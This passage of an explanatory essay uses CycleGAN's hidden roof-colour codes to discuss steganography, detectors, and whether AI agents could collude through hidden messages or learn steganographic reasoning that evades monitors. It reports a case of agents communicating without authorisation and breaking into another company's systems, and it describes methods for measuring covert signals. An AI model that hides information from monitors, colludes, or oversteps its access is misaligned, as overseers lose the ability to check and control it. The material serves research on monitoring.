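With either generator, D_Y receives each map a quarter of the time, and both generator pairs reconstruct every image perfectly. Four photographs can be paired with four maps in 24 ways, all with the same losses, but only one pairing is correct.

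D_Y could learn to penalise some shuffles if features appeared with unequal frequencies. For example, if half of all maps showed parks, exchanging parks with rivers would produce too many rivers. But Moriakov and colleagues show that any collection with continuous variation, such as gradual changes in lighting or object size, has some shuffle T that preserves its distribution. They also prove the converse of the argument above, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such shuffle.

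Real networks never reach perfect losses, but there is also a bound for approximate solutions. If T stretches the distance between two maps by at most a factor C (with C at least 1), the loss of the new pair is at most C times that of the old one. Mirroring does not stretch distances, so C is 1. Flipping every map therefore does not increase the loss, provided each map and its mirror image are equally common in the collection.

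The argument extends to a faint code, although neither paper applies it to one. Suppose F brightens a roof on the map by one level, on a scale of 0 to 255, when the real roof is red, and darkens it by one level when the real roof is grey. Another pair of generators could do the reverse. Both pairs would rebuild the same photographs, and if D_Y detects neither shift, every loss would be the same for both pairs. Someone who measured the shift on a map would therefore need G or a set of examples to work out the roof's colour.

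### What selects one pairing

If the losses don't determine which output corresponds to which input, something else in the training must. Moriakov and colleagues tested this by training CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits. The generators tended to permute the digits, for instance by turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, rather than choose the obvious solution of leaving every image unchanged. The ten digits are almost equally common in this dataset, much like the four maps in the table. The generator also passed each image through fully connected layers, which, unlike convolutions, don't tie each place in the output to the same place in the input. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the architecture strongly influences how often such permutations occur.

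Another test used brain scans, which look roughly the same when flipped from left to right. Flipping a trained CycleGAN's output raised its loss only from 0.83 to 1.01. But the match with the correct scan, measured by PSNR, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 dB when translating T1 scans into FLAIR, a roughly sevenfold increase in squared error. With an added penalty on the difference between each scan and its translation, weighted at 10, flipping raised the loss much more, from 0.46 to 2.31. The PSNR of the unflipped translation barely improved, to 24.6 dB.

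Galanti and colleagues had argued that such methods usually work despite the ambiguity because the correct translation is typically among the simplest that match the target distribution. On their account, a network with just enough layers will learn it, whereas a deeper network can also learn scrambled versions. They varied the depth of DiscoGAN, another 2017 method with a round trip, when training it to turn photographs of men into photographs of women. The table shows how far the outputs were from the distribution of real photographs of women, and how similar each output was to its source according to a face-recognition network.

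| Layers | Distance from the target distribution | Similarity to the source face |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 |

The deeper networks produced more typical photographs of women, but these were less similar to the photographs of men they started from. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable because the task requires changing the face. Still, the scores show that output can become more realistic while its connection to the source weakens.

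Galanti and colleagues expected useful symmetries to be rare in natural images. They trained DiscoGAN to translate a collection of images into itself, with a reward for changing the images, and found no rearrangement that preserved the distribution. This suggests that the ambiguity matters more for some data than for others. It is consistent with the result for digits, since faces, unlike digits, do not fall into ten equally common classes.

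*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows misaligned translations from both CycleGAN and newer flow-matching models, which learn how to move images gradually from one distribution to the other. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that one correctly matched pair can be enough to identify the right translation. In the example of the four maps, one known pair would still leave six possibilities. Their theorem rules out the wrong ones by also assuming that the true translation is sparse, meaning that each input value affects only a limited set of output values. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, they report that up to ten pairs are usually enough.

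The theorem also assumes that the true translation is invertible. Translation from aerial photographs to street maps is not invertible, because red and grey roofs look the same on a correct map. A few matched pairs could help F draw the right streets, but Shrestha and colleagues give no guarantee for non-invertible translations, where training CycleGAN most strongly favors hiding information.

### Codes that no detector could find

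D_Y tests only whether a map is typical of real maps, not whether it matches the photograph. A code can therefore get past D_Y either by changing the distribution of maps in a way D_Y doesn't detect or by not changing the distribution at all.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave a definition that separates these cases. It compares the distribution of ordinary images with that of images carrying a message. Write $p_Y$ for the distribution of real maps and $p_F$ for that of F's maps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

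$$D(p_Y \,\|\, p_F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log_2 \frac{p_Y(y)}{p_F(y)}\right]$$

where the average is over real maps. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the definition, a system is ε-secure if the divergence is less than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The divergence limits how accurate any detector can be. If it is 0.01 bits, and a map is equally likely to be real or to come from F, Pinsker's inequality implies that a detector shown one map can be right at most 52.9% of the time. The divergence adds up over independent maps, so the limit rises to about 79% for a detector shown a hundred maps from the same source. A code that is hard to detect in one image may therefore be detectable in a large collection.

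A perfectly secure code is possible when ordinary images contain some randomness. Suppose the real maps were scans of paper maps, and the grain of the paper made one pixel on each roof one level brighter or darker with equal probability. F could make that pixel brighter for red roofs and darker for grey ones. If half the roofs are red, F's maps have exactly the same distribution as the scans, so no detector that receives only maps could find the code. Someone who compared the maps with the photographs could find it easily, because the pixel's brightness would always match the roof's colour.

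*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* states that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a joint distribution of messages and images in which each has its required distribution. How much such a code can hold depends on how much ordinary images vary. The natural grain of a microscope image therefore leaves much more room than the flat colours of a street map.

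A suitable detector could have detected the code that Chu and colleagues found in street maps, because contrast enhancement revealed texture that was missing from the real map. CycleGAN's discriminator either did not learn to detect that texture or could not make the generator F remove it.

A large divergence under Cachin's definition doesn't prove that F hides anything, since F's maps could also differ from real ones by having crooked roads. The density model that told translated kidney stains from real ones had the same limitation. The definition also assumes a passive adversary, who inspects images without altering them. An adversary who added noise could destroy the code in the paper grain, even though no inspection of the maps could reveal it.

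### Training against a detector

Because F trains against D_Y, the codes most likely to survive are those D_Y fails to detect. Suppose F could record roof colours in either of two textures. The coarser one lowers the weighted reconstruction loss by 0.10 but raises the adversarial loss by 0.15, because D_Y often detects it. The finer one lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.08 but raises the adversarial loss by only 0.01. Training moves away from the coarse texture, which raises the total loss by 0.05, and towards the fine one, which lowers it by 0.07. If D_Y later learns to detect the fine texture, the gradient favours codes it still can't detect.

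Training adjusted F to produce maps that pass D_Y, so passing D_Y is only weak evidence that a map contains no hidden signal. A detector that was not used in training gives better evidence, as does a measure that was not one of the training losses, such as the honesty gap that Bashkirova and colleagues calculated.

A stronger discriminator would not necessarily end the hiding. Against the best possible discriminator, F does best when its maps have the same distribution as real ones, which is also Cachin's condition for perfect security. If real maps had paper grain, even a perfect discriminator would allow the code described above, and the cycle-consistency loss would still reward it. If real maps had perfectly flat colours, that discriminator would penalise any added texture. A better discriminator is therefore most useful against hiding when the target images are plain.

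The failure of particular detectors is weaker evidence of concealment than a small divergence. In *Style as Cover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide one picture in another, restyle the result to look like a given artwork, and send only the restyled version. Two detectors trained on a few examples were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. But Cachin's definition would require every detector to do about this badly, including one trained on many examples from this system.

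Many methods for hiding pictures slightly alter an ordinary image, so an investigator who obtains the original can subtract one from the other. Li and colleagues restyle the image partly to prevent this comparison. The comparison is also unavailable with CycleGAN, because there is no clean version of F's map to subtract. Even where a correct map exists, its roads and buildings may differ in shape from those in F's map, and those differences can obscure the faint ones that carry the hidden code.

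### Networks trained to hide pictures

Designers can also train networks to hide information deliberately. In *Hiding Images in Plain Sight*, Baluja (2017) trained networks to hide a colour image inside another of the same size. A preparation network transforms the secret image, and a hiding network combines the result with a cover image to make a container, which should look like the cover. A reveal network is trained to recover the secret from the container alone. All three networks are trained together. The hiding network corresponds to F and the reveal network to G, but here the designer chose the cover and intended the concealment.

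According to *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021), Baluja's system hides 24 bits per pixel, compared with less than 0.5 for HUGO, a traditional method. However, 24 bits is the nominal size of a colour pixel, and less information gets through because the recovered picture is only approximately right.

Many older methods put the message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where an investigator knows to look. Baluja reports that his networks instead compress the secret and spread it across all the available bits. *Decode and Transfer* (2019) notes that, in Baluja's work, it was hard to obtain a recognisable copy of the secret even after subtracting the original cover and enhancing the difference 20 times.

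Detecting that a container holds something is easier. *Multi-Image Steganography Using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes how researchers train a classifier with containers as positive examples and unaltered photographs as negative ones. *Your Secrets Are Showing* cites later work in which as few as 50 pairs of covers and containers from one system were enough to train an effective detector. Such a detector can show that a picture is hidden, but not what the picture looks like.

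### Reading a code without its receiver

*Your Secrets Are Showing* tests whether an outsider can also recover the hidden content. The researchers trained a hiding system called HiNet in the usual way, then applied its decoder, without further training, to containers made by other systems.

The recovered pictures were poor copies, with the cover still showing through, but people could often recognise what they depicted. To measure this, the researchers gave each recovered picture to a vision network, which searched for the original among all the secret pictures in the test. For photographs from the COCO dataset, the reported percentages imply 2,500 candidates, so guessing would put the right one first about 0.04% of the time. Searching with the container instead of the recovered picture did not find the secret, which shows that the matches depended on the decoder.

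The table gives the results for six of the systems. "More texture" means that HiNet was trained on covers with stronger texture and secrets with weaker texture. In the last column, HiNet was also trained with double the weight on the loss that protects the cover's low frequencies. The typical change to a pixel is converted from the reported PSNR and is on a scale of 0 to 255.

| System that hid the picture | Typical change to a pixel | Right picture first, ordinary HiNet | With more texture | With more texture and doubled loss |
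|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ectformer | 1.4 levels | 64.6% | 74.5% | 27.8% |
| URSMamba | 1.9 levels | 35.2% | 23.2% | 96.6% |
| EFCA-DIH | 1.4 levels | 31.0% | 57.9% | 70.0% |
| UDH | 2.7 levels | 23.3% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| StegFormer | 0.7 levels | 0.7% | 1.4% | 13.8% |
| Baluja's | 3.6 levels | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

An outsider can read some of these codes without the receiving network, but success varies greatly, and the size of the signal does not predict it. Baluja's system alters its covers more than any other in the study, yet its secrets are among the hardest to recover. Success also depends on the kind of secret. When the hidden pictures were logos, the search ranked the right one first for 22.4% of Baluja's containers.

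These results are consistent with the symmetry argument, even though nothing in the training made different systems use the same code. The argument shows only that the losses permit many codes, not that training reaches them all equally often. The researchers found that containers from different systems activated many of the same channels in HiNet's decoder. Much of this overlap remained after they scrambled the spatial arrangement of the hidden signal while keeping the strength of each frequency. Separately trained networks apparently end up using similar frequencies, and a decoder for one can respond to containers from another. The researchers say the precise mechanism is still an open question.

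HiNet's decoder may not work on CycleGAN's maps. The systems in the study all learned to hide one natural picture inside another, but F has a different task. The experiment with two trees also suggested that F's marks can spread well beyond an object and that their meaning depends on the rest of the map. A decoder trained on F's own maps is more likely to work.

### A new decoder for a frozen generator

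To build a decoder without using G, a researcher would freeze F, use it to translate several thousand photographs, and train a new network to predict from the resulting maps some detail that a correct map omits, such as the colour r of a particular roof. The researcher would then test the decoder on maps F made from photographs that neither network had trained on.

Success would show that the information is in the map, and it would set a lower limit on how much. If the decoder assigns the probability q to the true colour, then the information I that the map contains about r satisfies

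$$I(r; F(x)) \geq H(r) - \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(r \mid F(x))]$$

where H(r) is the uncertainty about the colour before anyone looks at the map. If red and grey roofs are equally common, H(r) is 1 bit. A decoder that always gives its preferred colour a probability of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time, has an average loss of 0.47 bits. The map must then contain at least 0.53 bits about each roof.

Some of that information could be visible. Red roofs, for example, may be more common on winding suburban streets, which a correct map also shows. The researcher should therefore train a second decoder on the correct maps, which are available for the Google Maps data. If the second decoder is right 60% of the time and the first 90%, F's maps very probably contain information that the correct maps don't. The second decoder has to be as capable and as well trained as the first, or the comparison will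 exaggerate the difference.

Even a clear difference would not show that G uses the information. A generator might leave traces of its input because its layers copy fine detail well, and the new decoder could learn to read traces that G ignores. To test this, the researcher could alter a map until the decoder changes its prediction from red to grey, then give the altered map to G. If G also changes the roof from red to grey while the rest of the photograph stays the same, both networks probably rely on the same signal. Repeating this with a generator trained without the cycle-consistency loss would help show whether that loss caused the signal.

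A decoder's failure to recover a hidden code would establish much less than its success. The decoder might be too small, have too few training examples, or look for the wrong detail. HiNet's decoder usually failed on Baluja's container images, although each held an entire picture that Baluja's own reveal network could recover. A decoder trained on the system's own outputs is a stronger test, but its failure still can't rule out a code it didn't learn to read.

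## What the cases suggest about collusion between AI systems

A trained pair of generators can share a code that outsiders may be unable to read. Some researchers worry that AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks and exchange messages, could develop one too. If a monitor checks only whether those messages look ordinary, as the discriminator D_Y checks maps, agents might coordinate through text that seems harmless. How strongly CycleGAN supports this worry depends on what counts as collusion and on whether agents learn under similar conditions.

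### Collusion and ordinary cooperation

AI systems can collude without intending to, under two published definitions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, as when firms fix prices, but this definition also covers systems that share a goal and pursue it together in a way nobody wanted. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules, and counts it as secret when the agents use steganography.

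Networks can pass information to each other without colluding. Zhu and colleagues trained F and G to rebuild photographs, which rewards F for passing on details. Nobody would object if F wrote roof colours into the extra channel that Chu and colleagues proposed. Hiding the colours in the map serves the same training objective, and nothing in the loss forbids it, though it departs from what the designers hoped for. The hidden signal therefore resembles secret collusion in being secret, but it does little of the harm.

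One test for collusion is whether the designers would still object if they could read the message. They would have little reason to object to a list of roof colours, but a regulator would object to two companies' programs agreeing on a price, even openly. Some of the later image cases come closer to collusion. CycleGAN labelled a car as building and tree, and hidden nuclei gave StarDist wrong labels, which left people who relied on the output worse off.

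Chu and colleagues put "cheat" in quotation marks when they described what the model learns to do, but press reports in 2018 and 2019 used the word more literally. Training rewarded realistic maps and accurate reconstructions, and F's maps met both goals, so the fault was in the loss function. "Deception" is no better if it implies an aim, because nothing in the training represents what a viewer believes.

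### When secrecy pays

Motwani and colleagues give a simple argument for why agents might collude in secret. Suppose an agent's objective J is the sum of two scores: g for its main goal, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and k for meeting conditions, such as not committing fraud. Collusion helps with the main goal whether or not it is secret, and the agent loses points on the conditions only if a monitor notices:

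$$g_{secret} = g_{open} > g_{ordinary}, \qquad k_{secret} = k_{ordinary} > k_{open}$$

Secret collusion then has the highest total. Motwani and colleagues also conclude that ordinary behaviour scores higher than open collusion, but that follows only if the penalty exceeds the gain. For example, if collusion raises g from 5 to 8 and detection subtracts 1 point, the totals are 5 for ordinary behaviour, 7 for open collusion and 8 for secret collusion, so the penalty would not deter even open collusion.

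The red and grey roofs fit this argument closely. The main goal corresponds to reconstruction and the conditions to realism. A faithful map is the ordinary behaviour, pink houses are the open collusion, and the faint texture is the secret collusion. The equality between $k_{secret}$ and $k_{ordinary}$ corresponds to the discriminator's inability to detect the faint texture. The argument does not refer to a wish to deceive, and Motwani and colleagues stress that secret collusion can arise merely from optimising a badly specified objective.

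### Reward and spare capacity

Four conditions stand out in the image cases: a reward for transferring information, spare capacity in the output, an observer less able than the receiver to detect the information, and a sender and receiver that adapt to each other.

Language-model agents can have a reward for coordinating. *PROVE* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI communicated without authorisation and together broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and no human directed the intrusion. An independent investigation found that the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks that nobody could solve. This is strong evidence that a reward can produce unwanted cooperation, but it is not evidence of a hidden code, because the account describes unauthorised messages rather than information concealed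 in ordinary ones.

AI systems may not need to exchange messages to collude. German petrol stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. The prices were public, so an inspector would have found no hidden signals.

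Text also has spare capacity, though much less than an image. Suppose a 300-word message has 30 places where either of two wordings would work. Those choices can carry 30 bits, compared with the 196,608 bits that a map could hold at one bit per value. But agents may need very little capacity, since one bit is enough to tell a partner whether to accept or reject an offer.

Paraphrasing every message would remove some of its capacity to carry hidden information, as rounding and filtering do with images. Motwani and colleagues prove that the amount of hidden information that survives ideal paraphrasing cannot exceed the entropy of the possible meanings. If eight messages with different meanings would serve a task equally well, the choice among them can carry up to 3 bits, whatever words the paraphraser uses.

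### A receiver that knows more than the observer

An observer can be weaker than the receiver without being less capable, since all it needs to lack is the code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this into a measurement. They compare the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted system of similar ability that does not know the code. Write $U_{rec}^{+}$ and $U_{rec}$ for the best average score that the receiver can reach on some task with and without the message, and use the same symbols for the sentinel. The steganographic gap is

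$$\Delta_{steg} = \big(U_{rec}^{+} - U_{rec}\big) - \big(U_{sen}^{+} - U_{sen}\big)$$

Suppose the task is to guess whether a roof is red or grey. Without a map, G and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time. With F's map, G is right every time, while the sentinel is right 60% of the time by using visible clues such as the shape of the street. The map improves G's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10. The gap is 40 points, so four fifths of the map's usefulness for this task is available only to G.

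The measurement is based on what the receiver does with a message, not on whether the message looks unusual. It could expose even a code like the one in the paper grain, which leaves the distribution of maps unchanged. It also doesn't require innocent examples for comparison, which are harder to get for language than for maps. A researcher can collect real maps, but collecting innocent reasoning by language models would require knowing which reasoning is innocent. Anwar and colleagues give an example of strange wording from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

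The result depends on the sentinel and the task. If the sentinel is simply worse at guessing roof colours, the gap will overstate how much information is hidden. If the message concerns trees and the test asks about roofs, the gap could be zero.

### One network cut in two

CycleGAN shows that a covert code can arise without instruction or intent. Whether or not the code is intended, a person checking the output faces the same problem, because the map looks ordinary but its hidden content affects what happens next. From their results, Chu and colleagues warned more broadly that designers should be careful with any loss that passes one network's output through another. The second network may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the first may learn to exploit this weakness.

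F and G differ from separate agents mainly in how they learned. A single optimiser trained both to reduce one reconstruction error, whose gradient passed back through G and the map into F. F and G therefore resemble two halves of a single autoencoder, with the map as its middle layer, and few people would describe the layers of one network as colluding.

Agents that exchange text rarely learn from gradients passed between them, as CycleGAN's networks do. Their messages consist of discrete words, which gradients do not ordinarily pass through, and agents from different companies do not train together. This is a strong objection to treating CycleGAN as a small model of two independent agents. The objection is weaker if agents can learn to pass hidden information without a shared gradient.

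### Shared rewards instead of gradients

A shared reward is one candidate. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, doesn't require a gradient through the receiver. Suppose the sender has information x and writes a message u with probability $p_{\theta_F}(u \mid x)$, and both agents receive a reward r. A standard result gives the sender's gradient as

$$\nabla_{\theta_F}\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\log p_{\theta_F}(u \mid x)\big]$$

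Training makes a message more likely if a high reward followed it. The receiver's weights do not appear in the update formula, so the sender can learn without access to them. But each attempt yields only one number, the reward, instead of a derivative for every part of the message.

An invented example shows how much harder this makes it to start a code. The sender can report a roof with wording A or wording B, which mean the same thing. The receiver guesses red with probability ½ + δ after A and ½ − δ after B, so when the roof is red, choosing A raises the chance of a reward by 2δ. If δ is zero, the sender has nothing to learn from. If δ is 0.01, the advantage is 2 percentage points, and the sender would have to try each wording about 1,250 times for the typical random error to shrink to that size. If δ is 0.2, about three tries of each would be enough.

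The receiver has the same problem, because it learns nothing until the sender favours one wording for red roofs. Each agent's small preference strengthens the other's, so a code can grow once it has begun. If both agents started with the same bias, the search would be much shorter.

The two agents may not need to change their weights to develop a private code. *Despite Instructions*, a preprint by Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), reports that some pairs of recent models came to share a private meaning for ordinary messages when their only common feedback was whether the pair had succeeded, though other pairs did not. If other groups confirm this, the lack of a gradient between agents will be a much weaker reason to dismiss the analogy with image-translation networks.

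In the image setting, a researcher could test directly whether hidden codes depend on joint gradients by blocking the gradient from G to F and giving F only a single score for each reconstruction. If F still learned to hide roof colours in the map, joint gradients would not be essential. If it didn't, the code found in 2017 would be weaker evidence about separate agents.

### Shared weights

Copies of one language model share a bias before they communicate. If each copy independently chooses option i with probability $p_i$, two copies make the same choice with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. A model that picks one number 70% of the time would match a copy of itself at least 49% of the time. Motwani and colleagues report that GPT-4 could agree with a copy on a random number in about half of attempts, on a simple code in about 56%, and on a complex one in about 16%. Those results are from 2024,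 but the mechanism still applies to newer models. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can run a trained system as millions of copies.

Shared weights also help a monitor that runs on the same model, because it tends to make the same choices and so may guess the code as easily as the receiver does. The receiver has an advantage when it also has information that the monitor lacks. Hammond and colleagues report that in experiments by Motwani and colleagues, background knowledge that the monitor lacked made hidden communication considerably more successful.

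In a related effect, subliminal learning, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model and sometimes acquires one of the teacher's traits, such as an obsession with cats, even though the text is on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists reports of this in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two smaller open models. It links the effect to LoRA, a way of adapting a model by training a small set of added weights, so the effect may be less general than it first appeared. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) still treats the effect as hidden transmission and finds that it forms clusters among related traits.

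Subliminal learning shows that text can carry information a reader would miss, even when the model writing it isn't rewarded for including it. However, only the student adapts. Unlike F, which adjusts its maps for G, the teacher doesn't adjust its output to make the trait easier to pick up, so the result is closer to a leak than to a code that two systems developed together.

### Language models under training pressure

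By 2023, Roger and Greenblatt had shown that language models can use a hidden code that someone gives them. Mathew and colleagues reported in 2024 that hidden messages could also emerge during training, when reinforcement learning rewarded models for a task and penalised them for what a monitor detected. According to later accounts, they also saw collusion emerge in models whose weights stayed fixed while other models rewrote their instructions.

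In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues trained models that write out their reasoning before answering. They rewarded correct answers and penalised certain words that the reasoning would normally contain. The models learned to avoid those words while still writing down the information they needed. In one task, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, near the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers inserted a fixed value into the reasoning. The models were therefore using what they wrote. In another task, the models did the same with names that had never appeared in training.

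These results came from small models and a monitor that only searched for forbidden strings, a far weaker observer than a person or another language model. In the task with the accuracy test, only one of the three final training runs succeeded. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel also object that the reasoning remained legible and was not hidden in innocent-looking text (*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, 2026).

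The work by Skaf and colleagues also resembles CycleGAN in that the same model writes the reasoning and reads it back, and as they note, training can improve both skills in parallel. This is closer to one network split in two than a conversation between agents is. CycleGAN may therefore be a better guide to what happens when developers penalise a single model's visible reasoning than to collusion between separate systems.

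Schulz and colleagues compared three abilities: hiding an existing message in ordinary text, reasoning openly in a form that people can't read, and carrying out hidden reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. They tested models using prompting, reinforcement learning and training on worked examples. In the table, percentages are the share of hidden values that came through correctly, and the last column gives the training steps needed to reach 95%.

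| Ability | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Several successes | Near 100% within about 100 steps | 300 to 2,100 steps |
| Unreadable but open reasoning | Improved answers only for GPT-5.5 | Near 100% almost at once | Under 200 steps |
| Hidden reasoning, ordinary tasks | No successes | 69% after 760 steps (chance is 50%) | 900 to 10,200 steps, or not learned |
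| Hidden reasoning, task with many arbitrary choices | One model of nine | 100% within about 20 steps | Learned much faster than on ordinary tasks |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model has to read its last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and write sensible text all at once. When the visible task leaves many choices open, the parts of the text that carry the code don't also have to serve that task. In that setting, GPT-5.5 solved the hidden problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% without any written reasoning. When training rewarded only the final answer, a smaller model stayed at chance, but a much larger one reached 100% by step 30.

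They find these results reassuring for people who monitor a model's reasoning, and report that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a production model. The results are less reassuring about collusion, because CycleGAN's signal corresponds to a hidden message. F already has the roof colour and only needs to pass it to G, so neither generator has to calculate anything in the map. Two agents could likewise coordinate by secretly passing on facts they already know, which models learned to do easily.

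Learning to use a code is different from developing one unprompted. Schulz and colleagues explicitly instructed or trained their models to hide information, and usually supplied the method. When a model designed its own method, the decoder was the same model, given a description of it. Separate agents would have to agree on a code without such help.

Stronger systems may learn hidden reasoning where the tested models failed. Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models and tested the most advanced ones only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods. Within each method, only the more capable models learned hidden reasoning.
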